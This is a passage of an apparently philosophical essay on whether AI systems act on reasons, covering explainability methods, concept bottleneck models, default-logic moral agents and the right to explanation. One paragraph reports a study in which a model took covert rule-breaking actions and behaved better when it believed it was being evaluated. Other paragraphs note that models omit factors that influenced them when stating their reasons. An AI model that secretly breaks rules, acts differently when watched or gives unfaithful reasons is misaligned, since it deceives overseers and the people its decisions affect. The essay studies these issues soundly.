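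An explanation that cites race might well be valuable to someone studying discrimination, but it is false as an account of what the model acts on, because the model would give two prisoners with the same age and criminal record the same score whatever their race. Schwarz's coffee drinker, who seemed to care about red cups, raised the same problem. The explanation's predictions have to hold in cases where the usual correlation between race and criminal record is absent, and an explanation that nobody has tested in such cases deserves little trust.

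Attributing beliefs to the wolf classifier doesn't improve our explanation of it. "The network believes that snow indicates a wolf" is no shorter than "snow in the background raises the score for wolf", and predicts exactly as much. Zerilli allows that an explanation without beliefs or desires would be just as good if it were equally brief and accurate, so his arguments support short, well-tested explanations but give us no particular reason to talk about the classifier's beliefs. Knowing the chess computer's goal does help, because it lets us predict moves in positions that nobody has seen before and that we have no rule for. But knowing that the classifier's goal is to label animals doesn't help us predict any label that the rule about snow didn't already predict.

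### Does working well require reasons?

Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons. They start from the point that people rely on these systems because they are useful.

One argument that a system can have reasons without stating them starts from its success. A hiring system that recommends good candidates for many different vacancies is not just lucky, so its recommendations must depend on facts that favour those candidates, such as their skill or accuracy under pressure. Suppose "motivating reason" is used in a functional sense, for any information that plays the role of favouring an output, whether or not the system is aware of it. Then the hiring system has motivating reasons, and most of them are good ones.

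But a system can succeed by responding to signs of what matters. The shortlisting system that learned to look for a blue banner works well as long as the banner accompanies the qualification. Its success is evidence that it responds to something correlated with a good reason in the cases where people have used it, but not that it responds to the reason itself. The functional sense also covers very simple systems. A thermostat works very well, and the information that the room is below 22 degrees plays the role of favouring heat. Dennett applies the intentional stance to thermostats. Anyone who finds it absurd to say that a thermostat has reasons needs a further condition that excludes thermostats but not people.

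In the interview *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (Schmidt and Steffen, 2025), Schmidt, a co-author of *The Reasons of AI Systems*, cites the philosopher Helen Steward, who holds that human actions are exercises of two-way powers. Standing at an open fridge, you can reach for the apple juice or not. A fragile glass has only a one-way power, because it breaks whenever something hits it hard enough. Schmidt thinks that current AI systems plausibly lack two-way powers, and suspects that real understanding may depend on consciousness. If she is right, AI systems have reasons in a weaker sense than we do, because they act on them without understanding them and without being able to refrain.

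The test is hard to apply to language models. Many choose their words partly at random, so the same model can accept or reject the same candidate in identical circumstances. This variation isn't enough to show a two-way power, since a die can also land differently each time and has no such power. The power has to belong to the agent, and it is unclear how we could tell whether a model has it.

### Does 550 mean anything?

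Considerations have content. For example, "She missed four payments" is about Lucie and can be true or false. If nothing in SmartCredit is about anything, it cannot have reasons, however well it works.

Cappelen and Dever's character Lucie accepts that 550 measures her creditworthiness, but asks what makes it a measure rather than just a number on a screen. She then asks how this meaningful result came from other meaningful considerations that SmartCredit took into account. The bank at first replies that no single unit's output means anything and that only the network as a whole gives it information. Lucie doubts that meaningless calculations could produce a verdict on her.

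Cappelen and Dever favour an externalist answer, on which content depends on a system's relations to things outside it. They start from the idea that SmartCredit's outputs are about risk because of its causal history, which leads back through its training to human assessors' judgments of real people. If another network, trained to predict a taste for French film, ended up by coincidence with exactly the same parameters, it would also produce 550 for Lucie, but on this kind of view its 550 would be about films.

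Whether the wolf classifier can make a mistake also depends on its history. If its output is about wolves, it is wrong when it labels a husky in the snow a wolf, but if its output is about whatever triggers it, in this case snow, it has made no mistake. Zerilli's criticism that snow is a bad ground for the label therefore holds only if the output is about wolves, which we can't establish from the network's responses alone.

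But an output can have content without any reasons behind it. A fuel gauge can indicate that the tank is empty without having a reason to. To answer Lucie's last question, the bank would need to show her states between input and output that are about her income or her late payments, and it has none to show. The evidence is better for language models. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude, its answer about legs changed, as we would expect if the state they replaced was about spiders.

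Such content can be real even if, as a sceptic might say, it is all borrowed from the people who wrote the training text. People also learn most of their words from others, and a child who has never seen a platypus can still have thoughts about one.

### Must a system see the consideration as counting?

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues against Zerilli and against Baum and colleagues. Philosophers' accounts of reason explanations fall into two main families, and he thinks the tools of explainable AI don't provide reason explanations under either.

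On causal or dispositional accounts, a person's reasons for acting depend on the states that caused or disposed her to act. These states must ground a normative attitude, which means that she takes the consideration to count in favour of what she does. Graff objects that it is unclear how the causal or dispositional states of a black-box model could ground such an attitude. Cold can cause a pipe to burst although pipes have no attitudes, so the fact that snow causes the classifier to output "wolf" does not show that the classifier takes snow to count in favour of that output.

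Nobody has a clear account of how the states of neurons ground normative attitudes in people, so the lack of a clear account for a learned system doesn't by itself settle whether it has them. We still attribute these attitudes to people, largely because of what they are disposed to do. For example, a loan officer who takes late payments to count against a borrower is more reluctant to lend to people who have paid late, and she treats similar borrowers alike. If a file has no payment history, she looks for one. If she learns that the bank's own error made the payments late, she stops holding them against the borrower.

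SmartCredit does only a little of this. Late payments may consistently lower its scores across borrowers. But it can't look for a missing payment history, and if none of its inputs records whose fault a late payment was, evidence of the bank's error can't change how it treats the payment. So Graff's doubt seems justified for SmartCredit. Other black boxes might still have the attitude, because a more flexible network could have more of these dispositions. If a system had all of them, anyone who still denied that it took late payments to count against Lucie would need a different argument, such as that it lacks consciousness.

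### Why did that matter?

On interpretative accounts, a reason explanation shows the decision in a positive light from the decider's own perspective. Graff argues that whoever gives the explanation must therefore be able to accurately answer further questions about why the decider saw the choice that way. The explanation also assumes, he says, that the decider has concerns and beliefs we can recognise. He thinks black-box models and the methods designed to explain them meet neither condition.

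Suppose a human recruiter rejects Nora because she left her last job quickly. Asked why that matters, the recruiter can say that she might leave again, and that the firm would then have to train someone else. Each answer makes the one before it more intelligible, and the last is a concern that anyone can understand. If a hiring algorithm counts leaving early against Nora, it does so because leaving early went with poor performance in the training data. This explains how the algorithm came to respond as it does, but not what it treated as bad about leaving early.

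A medical example that Zerilli discusses fits Graff's point well. A system may find that patients with asthma are more likely to recover from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat them more aggressively. A doctor who hears only that the system counts asthma as a good sign could send home a patient who needs urgent care. Zerilli agrees that we need a deeper explanation here, and that sometimes there is none because we know only the correlation. He treats such cases as exceptions, but how often they occur depends on the field. They may be rare in lending, where people have long thought about why a missed payment matters, and common wherever someone uses a network precisely because it finds patterns that nobody had noticed.

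A defender of machine reasons could answer that people's explanations also come to an end. Someone asked why she likes sweet things may have nothing to add. For some machines, we can answer more than one "why". A chess computer moved its knight to protect its queen, and it protected the queen because it is trying to win and would probably lose without her. This explanation is accurate if the program's moves change as they should when the queen is no longer threatened. So the interpretative account does not rule out machines in general. It causes most trouble for systems that map inputs to a single label, because they have no further aims that could explain their outputs.

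Graff's title makes a claim about what the tools provide, which is narrower than the claim that the systems have no reasons. Even if a chess program moved its knight to protect its queen, a heat map of the board would not show that reason. The narrower claim is easier to accept, because feature weights and saliency maps do not show why a feature counts. They could not answer Nora's further questions even if the system had reasons that would answer them.

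### Agents built on language models

Both of Graff's arguments are harder to sustain against an agent built on a language model. Such an agent receives a goal, plans steps towards it and can look things up. Suppose it books a train for its user when a flight was cheaper. When she asks why, it says she wanted to keep her emissions down, and it can answer as many further questions as she likes. Given the evidence on stated reasons, she can't assume the answers are true, but she can check them. She could tell the agent that the line uses old diesel engines and that the trip would produce more emissions than the flight. If it switches to the flight, and switches back when she says she confused two railway lines, it was choosing the train to keep emissions down.

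This is another form of the loan officer's reaction to the bank's error. It also tests for the distinction Schwarz found missing from Dietrich and List's theory, between what matters to a chooser in itself and what matters only as a means. We can't run this test on SmartCredit, because we can't give it any information that its inputs don't already cover.

Language models would not pass every time. Some of those that Blandfort and colleagues tested explained saving the smaller group by the years its members had left to live, which is a recognisable concern. But GPT-5.2 gave less weight to poverty when the prompt contained an incorrect sum, and it is hard to imagine any perspective from which that looks sensible. Irrelevant factors also shift people's choices, and we usually explain some of a person's behaviour by her reasons and some by tiredness or bad lighting. We could divide up a model's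 behaviour in the same way. Whether a language model has reasons would then be a question about particular choices rather than the model as a whole.

The concerns a model acts on may also belong to a character it is playing rather than to the model itself. When GPT-4o chose condos for an invented character called Macbeth, the preference for low ceilings was Macbeth's. Similarly, an estate agent chooses flats because her client likes them, but she also has concerns that she brings to every client, such as her fee. To find a model's own concerns, we would have to look for considerations that influence its choices whichever character it is playing.

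### Are people any less opaque?

The argument from parity assumes that people's explanations are not much better than those we can give for machines. Zerilli sees no basis for thinking that a trained classifier's "reasons" are a worse guide to its behaviour than a person's reasons are to hers. The classifier isn't sophisticated enough to deceive anyone, and it is probably simpler than a brain.

Defenders of this comparison often cite experiments on choice blindness by Petter Johansson and colleagues. Participants looked at photographs of two faces and picked the more attractive one. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give some of them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely explained a choice they had not made. If people make up reasons this easily, it seems unfair to demand a complete and accurate account from a machine.

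The comparison leaves out that giving a reason can change how a person acts afterwards. Suppose a recruiter says that she turned a candidate down for lack of experience. If she hires someone even less experienced the next week, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. To avoid this, she will tend to make experience count, even if it played no part in the first decision. Some philosophers call this mindshaping, because describing our own minds partly brings them into line with the description. Later choice-blindness experiments fit the idea. When participants saw the same two faces again, they tended to choose the one they had defended, not the one they had originally picked. In another experiment, people who received false feedback about their own political ratings often kept the new opinion a week later, especially if they had argued for it.

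A classifier, by contrast, does not adjust itself to match the explanation a tool gives of it. Suppose LIME indicates that a risk model relied on a prisoner's age when it really relied on his ethnicity. The explanation will still be wrong next year unless a programmer finds the mistake. The developers could force the network to match the simpler explanation, but they would lose the accuracy that made them want a network. So people who hear a machine's "reasons" may trust them partly because they wrongly expect the machine to adjust its behavior to match.

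This is a good objection to treating the two kinds of opacity as equal, but the evidence for it has gaps. The experiments showed that people stood by the *choices* they had defended, but did not establish that the reasons they gave came to drive those choices. Someone could keep picking the second face for reasons other than the smile she mentioned. Mindshaping also affects only later decisions. If the recruiter misdescribed why she rejected Nora, her later consistency may help other applicants, but what she told Nora is still false.

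Researchers could ask judges to explain a set of bail decisions, have a tool explain a network's decisions on the same cases, and compare how well each set of explanations predicts later decisions. The closest evidence so far is Plunkett and colleagues' test of reported weights. Trained language models came close to the best human result, but only for choices between options with known attributes.

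Language models fall somewhere between the recruiter and the classifier. A reason that a model has stated stays in the conversation and can influence what the model writes next, but it doesn't affect the next user's conversation unless someone stores it. Training can create a more lasting connection between what a model says and what it does. Gurnee and colleagues made Claude Haiku 4.5 more honest in its work by training it to write about ethical principles. But there the researchers regulated the model, whereas the recruiter holds herself to her word because her colleagues will hold her to it.

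In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad asks whether language models give reasons by the standard of the philosopher Robert Brandom. For Brandom, giving a reason means taking on commitments. A speaker can lose her entitlement to a claim if it conflicts with something else she has said, and she is bound by how she repairs or withdraws it. The paper's test case is Claude Sonnet's short answer to whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. We could apply Brandom's standard by having a model defend one policy with a principle, then asking about another policy where the principle gives an awkward result. A model that gives up either the principle or the verdict is doing part of what Brandom requires. But if it then offers the next user the opposite principle, its commitment lasted for only one conversation.

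### What a reasons structure leaves open

Dietrich and List's theory identifies what a chooser cares about but doesn't define caring. Even a thermostat has a reasons structure, in which temperature is a context property that reverses its ranking of heating and not heating. So a system whose choices fit such a structure may still lack the normative attitude that Graff has in mind.

The theory can still help both sides. It would rule out the explanation of the risk model that cites race, because a structure that makes race salient wrongly predicts different scores for prisoners of different races who have the same age and record. Zerilli's two conditions do not include this test. Graff prefers to treat the explanations that explainable AI provides as causal, and he could accept a reasons structure as a summary of what a system's choices respond to in each context. Zerilli and Graff could therefore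 use the same description of the wolf classifier while still disagreeing about whether it describes a reason.

For that classifier, the disagreement is mostly about the word "reason". Both sides can accept that snow raised the score for "wolf", that knowing this lets us predict other labels, and that the network never thought about wolves. Zerilli claims little more than this when he writes of "analogical" beliefs.

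The choice of word may affect users, however, and researchers could test whether it does. Graff warns that talk of reasons could give users false expectations and lead them to rely on a system too much. Researchers could tell one group that late payments lowered Lucie's score, and another that late payments were the system's reason for the low score. They could then ask both groups what the system would do if the bank admitted that the late payments were the bank's fault. If more people in the second group expected the score to rise, that would be a strong practical argument for avoiding the word "reason" with systems like SmartCredit, even for someone who accepts the analogy. If the groups answered alike, Graff's warning would be much weaker.

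For agents, more of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether an agent drops a consideration when it learns that the consideration no longer serves its goal, and whether its answers to "why did that matter?" predict what it does in new cases. If agents repeatedly passed such tests, that would count against extending Graff's interpretative argument to them. The argument of Schmidt and colleagues would be weaker if many systems turned out to work well by relying on features like blue banners.

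These tests would not persuade someone who thinks that taking a consideration to count requires consciousness. For someone who uses "reason" in the functional sense, proof that a system lacks consciousness would be irrelevant. In the interview with Steffen, Schmidt says that we may not be able to tell whether a machine has become conscious, so this part of the dispute could remain unresolved whatever we learn about how machines behave.

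Whether to hold a network to the same standard as people is partly a question of values. Two people could agree that a parole board and a network are equally hard to understand, and one might still hold the network to a higher standard because a mistake in it would affect every prisoner it scores, while a biased board member sits on only some of the cases.

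## Can a system be built to decide on explicit reasons?

Engineers can choose the considerations in advance and build a system that has to base its decisions on them. Nobody chose considerations for SmartCredit in this way.

### Deciding through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. One reads the raw input x, such as a CV, and estimates a short list c of concepts that people have named. The other sees only that list and makes the decision y:

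c = g(x), y = f(c).

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, who named the design in 2020, tested it on bird photographs and on knee X-rays, where the concepts included bone spurs. Their models were about as accurate as ordinary networks and became more accurate when someone corrected their mistakes about the concepts.

Suppose a shortlisting model of this kind estimates long experience (L), a formal qualification (Q) and an early start (N), each between 0 and 1. It calculates 2L + 3Q + N and shortlists anyone whose total is at least 4. For one CV, it estimates L at 0.9, Q at 0.1 and N at 0.5, which gives 2.6, so it rejects the candidate. A recruiter looks at the three estimates and sees that the network has failed to recognise a foreign diploma. She sets Q to 1, the total rises to 5.3, and the model shortlists the candidate.

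To correct SmartCredit in this way, the bank would first have to find the concept among the network's activations and show that the decision depended on it. In the bottleneck model, the designers put the concept on the only route to the decision. Q has a positive weight, so it always counts in a candidate's favour.

That is true only if the Q score measures qualification and nothing else. The scores are decimals, so they can carry extra information. Suppose past recruiters favoured CVs with the blue banner, and the banner isn't on the list of concepts. If the designers train both parts together, the network can fit the past decisions better by giving qualified candidates a Q of 0.95 when the banner is present and 0.85 when it is not. A reader would take both scores to mean "qualified". But for a candidate with L at 0.4 and N at 0.5, the totals are 4.15 and 3.85, so the banner decides whether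 she gets an interview.

Researchers call this leakage. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that concept scores can carry information beyond the named concepts, and that the obvious remedies don't fully work. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes most of the extra information, but it also removes the network's uncertainty about an ambiguous diploma. Leakage also makes corrections less predictable, because a recruiter who sets Q to exactly 1 erases any extra information in the score. Leakage improves accuracy most when the list of concepts omits something that helps predict the decisions, so a designer who wants to prevent it has to find a better list or accept lower accuracy.

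### A promise and a drowning child

A bottleneck model still learns from data how much each concept counts. Designers who want to specify this too can write rules that link considerations to actions. *The Logic of Reasons* (2018) describes how the philosopher John Horty developed a logic for such rules by adapting Raymond Reiter's default logic, in which a rule holds unless something overrides it.

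Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and on the way you come across a drowning child. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, use this standard philosophical case to show how one reason can outweigh another. In Horty's logic, we describe it with three ingredients:

- *Facts*: you made a promise, a child is drowning, and you can't both keep the appointment and help.
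- *Default rules*: a promise is a reason to keep the appointment (δ₁), and a drowning child is a reason to help (δ₂).
- *Priorities*: δ₂ ranks above δ₁, written δ₁ < δ₂.

We then look for a set S of rules that an ideal reasoner could act on. Given S, a rule is *triggered* if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the rules in S. It is *conflicted* if those facts and conclusions imply that its own conclusion is false. It is *defeated* if its conclusion is incompatible, given the facts, with the conclusion of a triggered rule of higher priority. A rule is *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. S qualifies if it contains exactly the rules that are binding given S.

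| S | Rules that are binding given S | Does S pass? |
|---|---|---|
| **No rules** | δ₂ | No |
| **δ₁ only** | None: helping conflicts with the appointment, and δ₂ defeats δ₁ | No |
| **δ₂ only** | δ₂ | Yes |
| **Both** | None: their conclusions contradict each other | No |

So the agent helps, and it can cite the child's danger as its reason. Your promise remains a reason even when the other rule defeats it. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that the promise can still explain why you feel you should apologise to your friend.

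An agent that decides in this way leaves a record of its reasons that its choices alone could not provide. Observers of the shortlisting system could not always tell whether it had ignored a qualification or whether other reasons had outweighed it. In a default theory, an outweighed qualification still triggers a rule, but another rule overrides it. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), Horty extends the logic to exclusionary reasons, which remove another reason from consideration instead of outweighing it. A designer could make urgency an exclusionary reason to disregard qualifications, and anyone who read the rules could see this.

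### An agent on a bridge

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, propose using Horty's logic to constrain a reinforcement learner, a system that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In their example, an agent on a simple grid must carry a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent walks into someone on the bridge, it pushes them into the water.

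At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It notes the morally relevant facts, such as that someone is on the bridge or that someone is drowning.
2. It finds the rules these facts trigger, and checks whether any single next move would comply with all of them. If none would, it treats the obligations as incompatible.
3. It works out which sets of rules pass Horty's test, and picks one at random if there are several.
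4. It rules out every move that does not comply with the chosen set, and then takes whichever remaining move its training favours.

A "moral judge", who can be a person, corrects the agent after it acts. Suppose the agent has rules for waiting and for rescuing but no priority between them. Someone is drowning on the far side, someone else is blocking the bridge, and the agent happens to wait. The judge tells it that it should have attempted the rescue because a person was drowning. The agent then ranks the rescue rule above the waiting rule. If it had lacked the rescue rule, it would have added it too. The next time it faces the same situation, it will attempt the rescue.

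Dargasz (2025) built the first version in a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. She trained separate neural networks to deliver the package, to rescue people and to predict which moves would push someone in. An automated judge with hand-written rules then gave the agent feedback for 100 episodes, and the agent learned both rules and their intended priority. For comparison, she trained another agent with a method from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. This method combines the rewards for delivering, rescuing and not pushing into one number, with enough weight on the moral rewards that the best strategy always puts them first.

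| Results over 1,000 episodes | Agent with explicit reasons | Agent trained on combined rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **Packages delivered** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Rescues, out of episodes in which someone was in the water** | 631 of 631 | 874 of 874 |
| **People pushed off the bridge** | 44 | 0 |

The number of pushes equals the number of episodes in which the agent with explicit reasons detected a conflict between its obligations, so it seems to have acted on its stated priorities, as its designer intended. But it was possible to meet both obligations, since the other agent waited one step for the person on the bridge to move and still reached the drowning person in time. Baum and colleagues' procedure checks for conflicts only in the next move, which would explain why the agent with explicit reasons detected a conflict. "It pushed him because someone was drowning" can therefore be a faithful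 explanation of what the agent did but a poor justification for it.

Dargasz replies that the judge was not supposed to know how long a person could stay afloat, or whether a collision would push someone in. Without that knowledge, putting the rescue first is arguably sound. She also points out that the rival had learned details specific to one map. It walked to where a person was going to fall in and waited there, while the reason-based agent continued its delivery until someone needed help. Rules about drowning people should transfer better to other maps.

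Her tests with chance events weaken this defence. Every episode began with the dilemma, and a collision had a 50% chance of pushing the person into the water. When a person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent pushed someone into the water in 456 of 1,000 episodes and completed the rescue in 761. When the chance of drowning was 30%, it pushed someone into the water in 450 episodes and completed the rescue in only 413. Its reasoning was the same both times because its rules did not refer to the chance of success. Dargasz acknowledges that people might object more strongly to the priority after seeing these results, but does not settle how large a change in the odds should alter the priority.

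The rules also left much of the behaviour to the networks. The judge's rules prohibited stepping onto the bridge while anyone was on it, but Dargasz had penalised the network only for pushing people, so it stepped onto the bridge anyway. The rescue network went to the nearest person first, so if the agent pushed someone in on its way to a rescue, it would pull that person out before the one it had set out to save. A reader of the rules would know why the agent had started a rescue, but not why it saved people in that order.

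### Why not just use rewards?

Knoks and Slavkovik argue that explicit reasons are still needed, even though the agent trained on combined rewards did better on the bridge. Their argument comes from metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies the concepts common to morality, prudence and other systems of norms. A reward is a single number for an action in a situation. We could call a positive number a reason for the action and a negative one a reason against it, but most actions have several reasons for and against them, and reasons of different kinds don't always add up. The immediate pleasure of a cigarette is a reason to smoke it and the effect on health is a reason not to, but a single total records neither. When an agent is trained on such totals, the best explanation it can provide for an action is that it maximised its reward.

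Knoks and Slavkovik apply this to three earlier proposals. In one, a system playing Pac-Man learns from demonstrations not to eat ghosts. They object that its learned rewards mix game points with intended moral penalties, leaving no separate moral standard for calling its behaviour moral. They prefer the work of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which starts with a separate reward for each value. But that work ranks the values in a fixed order of importance, even though a promise that matters less than a child's life may matter more than someone's minor inconvenience.

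The same objection applies to Baum and colleagues' agent, whose priorities are also fixed once it has learned them. Horty's 2007 paper offers a solution in which the agent uses default reasoning to establish the priorities too. A rule could then put rescues first only when the rescuer is likely to arrive in time, which would help with the worst of Dargasz's results. But the designers would have to write or teach many more rules.

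Knoks and Slavkovik also distinguish two questions that an explanation might answer. The first is why helping the child is right overall, which we can answer by citing the danger she is in. The second is why her danger is a reason to help. Answering that takes a moral theory, which might appeal to bad consequences or to respect for her dignity. An agent with default rules can answer only the first question, because its rule just links danger to helping. A hiring system with default rules therefore could not tell Nora why an early departure should count against her.

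### Adding reasons to a therapy assistant

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to other AI agents, including language models. In its architecture, GRACE, a moral module uses Horty's logic to determine which kinds of action are permissible. The original agent then chooses the permissible action that best serves its goal, and a guard blocks any action that doesn't comply.

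An imaginary therapy assistant illustrates this. It starts with a rule to protect private information and a higher-priority rule to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the moral module permits only actions that protect it, and the assistant does nothing. An overseer objects that the assistant should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The module then adds a rule to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above the privacy rule.

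Then the patient sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. Reporting the risk now conflicts with following his wish, and neither has priority over the other. GRACE permits both and leaves the choice to the original agent, which can estimate how serious the danger is. If the agent decides to call for help, the guard checks that it is dialing an emergency number.

Jahn and colleagues present this as a strength, since a neural network can judge details that no rule anticipates. But it leaves the hardest decision without an explicit reason. The explicit reasons can explain why calling for help was permissible, but not why the assistant did that rather than respect the patient's wish, which is what he would probably ask.

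The example is also meant to show how such systems cope with unforeseen situations. Designers who write all the rules beforehand will miss some, and an overseer's corrections can fill the gaps. However, a rule about foreseeable harm is useful only if the system can recognise it. Some component has to tell a threat of self-harm from a joke about a hard workout, and the correction does not teach it how. In Baum and colleagues' version, the judge can cite only facts from a list the designers supplied. Corrections can connect those facts to new duties, but, as in concept bottleneck models, a consideration missing from the list needs a new label and some way to detect it.

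Jahn and colleagues reply that reasons mostly stay the same across contexts. Harm counts against an action in both transport and therapy, so a new setting should add exceptions without overturning what the system has learned. This is plausible for harm but less so for reasons in general. For example, a remark's likelihood of making people laugh is a reason to make it at a party but may be a reason not to make it at a funeral.

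Explicit reasons may also make a system worse at its job. On one of Dargasz's maps, a person who never moved was blocking one of two bridges. An agent that had learned its route before the moral constraint applied kept trying to cross there, and delivered nothing in 1,000 attempts. When she trained it with the constraint in place, it took the other bridge every time and pushed nobody. Avoiding the loss required retraining the agent, so adding a moral module to a finished agent may not be enough. Jahn and colleagues have proof-of-concept software for reinforcement learners and language models, but have yet to measure how much the full architecture reduces performance or how well it learns from real overseers.

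### Models that reason from a written policy

Developers of language models have mostly written their principles in ordinary prose rather than as formal rules, and trained the models on them. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own draft answers using written principles, and the developers train it on the rewritten versions. In further training, an AI model uses the principles to judge which of two answers is better. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, the model learns to recall relevant passages of a policy and reason about them before it answers.

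Prose makes it much easier to supply a vocabulary of reasons. A principle such as "respect people's privacy" applies to cases that no list of facts covers, and the model can interpret it for each case. Its reasoning may quote a passage as the basis for the decision. But unlike a bottleneck, this design doesn't make the decision depend on that passage. Jahn and colleagues criticise Constitutional AI for relying on the reasoning of an opaque network without a transparent way to justify its decisions. Models often leave out factors that influenced their decisions when they state their reasons, so a quotation from the policy is weak evidence that the policy determined the choice.

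In the 2025 study *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 to reason from principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases in their tests. But the model also behaved better when it believed that someone was evaluating it, and the researchers could not rule out that this belief caused part of the improvement. So the training clearly changed what the model did, but the low rate doesn't show that the principles decided each case.

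A more direct test would give a model two versions of the policy that differ in one clause, such as whether it may discuss drug doses with nurses, and check whether its answers change only for nurses. If the model quotes the new clause but answers as before, the clause isn't determining its answers. Models trained on a policy are harder to test, because their parameters still reflect the old version when a new one appears in the prompt. Researchers might have to train a separate model on each version.

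### When reasons do not settle the choice

Even a complete and accurate set of reasons may fail to favour one option. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises this problem for a philosophical framework that grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons. Under this framework, people have meaningful control over a system only if it responds to the relevant human moral reasons and someone who understands what it can do accepts responsibility for it. To meet the first condition, the system must identify the reasons, weigh them and act on the result. Kozlovski argues that the framework's supporters have said little about cases where weighing the reasons yields no single best option.

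Suppose one candidate has 20 years' experience and another has an outstanding qualification, and a careful recruiter can't say that either is better. They may not be equally good either. If they were, any small advantage would break the tie, but learning that one could start a day earlier might leave the recruiter just as undecided. Philosophers call such options incomparable.

A weighted score can't represent this. Any two scores are either equal or one is higher, so the bottleneck model will rank a candidate with 4.15 points above one with 4.14, and the difference will look like a reason. Default logic handles the case better because its priorities can be incomplete. If neither rule outranks the other, acting on either passes Horty's test, and anyone who inspects the system can see that its reasons allowed both choices.

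When the reasons leave more than one option open, something still has to choose between them. Baum and colleagues' agent picks at random, which seems fair between two good candidates but disturbing when someone is drowning. GRACE leaves the choice to the original agent, whose reasons for choosing may be hidden. Designers could also have a person decide, but that works only if there is time to ask.

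Learning from corrections can also turn a slight preference into a strict rule. Whenever the judge says that Baum and colleagues' agent should have acted on a different reason, the agent gives that reason strict priority. Suppose the agent chooses the more experienced candidate, and the judge corrects it but only leans towards the better qualified one. The agent will then rank qualifications above experience in every such conflict, although the reasons never required this.

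## What explanation is owed to people whom a decision affects?

Herbert, a human resources manager, has to fill an important post. A hiring system ranks the applicants for him and puts April, a Black woman, last, so he rejects her. The system ranked her last because of her race and gender. Herbert doesn't know this, and he has no particular reason to suspect it, since a trustworthy organisation accredited the system.

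Some philosophers use this case to argue for explanations by reasons. They start from the claim that someone should be answerable when a decision wrongs a person. If Herbert can expect blame for discriminating, he has an incentive to be careful. April also has a claim of justice. Berta, who suffers a similar harm from a natural disaster, has nobody to blame, but people built, bought and used the system that harmed April, and it seems wrong that none of them should have to admit the fault and make amends.

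They argue that a person should therefore usually make the final decision. If the system rejected applicants by itself, April could blame only the people who had developed or bought it, and they might have a good excuse. Developers often lack the data to test for bias against a particular group, and harm to a small group can go unnoticed in the overall statistics. The system might even be the least biased one anyone could have built. They allow exceptions when the stakes are low and in cases such as self-driving cars, where there may be no time to involve a person.

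Having Herbert decide is not enough, however, because people are directly responsible only for what they could have known they were doing. If someone flips a light switch and a freak fault electrocutes her neighbour, she is not to blame. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but cannot know that he is discriminating against her. He would know if he had an explanation that cited her race and gender. If it cited her college, hobbies and postcode instead, he might at least become suspicious, provided he knew that the college was historically Black. He could then check how the system had ranked similar candidates.

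### When the manager and the system disagree

Now suppose that Herbert read the applications first and put April in his top three because of her work experience, her grades at Yale and her foreign language. The system puts her in the top ten but not the top three. It may be biased, or it may have learned that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which, so it would be arbitrary to follow either its ranking or his own. If he followed the system only when it agreed with him, it would be of no use to him.

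To settle the disagreement, Herbert needs to know which facts the system relied on and what it counted each one for or against. Suppose he and the system both have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. Because of the bribe, the system gives April no credit for her Yale degree. It also counts the bribe as a reason against hiring her, because it suggests a lack of integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees that the degree no longer counts, but he thinks a rich and well-connected family would be an asset to the company.

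Herbert would learn from a counterfactual explanation that the system would have recommended April if her mother had not paid the bribe. This is true, but he still wouldn't know whether the bribe counted against her, stopped the degree from counting for her, or did both. He accepts one of these roles and rejects the other. Learning that "bribe" had a large negative weight wouldn't show him which role it played either.

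This part of the argument is convincing, but it assumes that the explanation is faithful. Its defenders suggest getting reasons from a LIME-style imitation of the system, but those reasons might leave out April's race even if the system acted on it. The written reasoning in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments never mentioned race or gender, so it would have left Herbert no better informed, though probably more confident.

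The argument also concerns what Herbert needs to know. April benefits because someone becomes answerable to her, but Herbert could meet every condition in the argument without telling her anything, so her own claim to an explanation needs a separate defence.

### Judging outcomes instead

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, considers the purpose of explaining decisions to the people they affect. Explanations would make decisions more transparent, which would help people judge whether a decision was fair, keep control of their own lives, and notice when a system harms society more widely.

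Taylor argues that an explanation for these purposes must identify something that made a difference to the decision, at the level of detail the person needs. Suppose a lender refuses someone a mortgage because she has no long-term loan history. Knowing this may help her with her next application, but she also needs to know why loan history counts to judge whether the refusal was fair. It might be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it might count only because affluent people are more likely to have it, in which case using it could entrench inequality.

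Taylor doubts that automated systems can provide this. When a system is complex, it may be impossible to find out even which factors affected its decision. Asking a machine for its reasons may make no sense, like asking a cloud why it rained on you. The company that uses the system does have reasons, but it often keeps them secret. Proper explanations would also require banks, hospitals and police forces to accept far more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever faced. These difficulties matter because, for Taylor, people have a right to explanations only if the case for them is strong enough to justify the burden of providing them.

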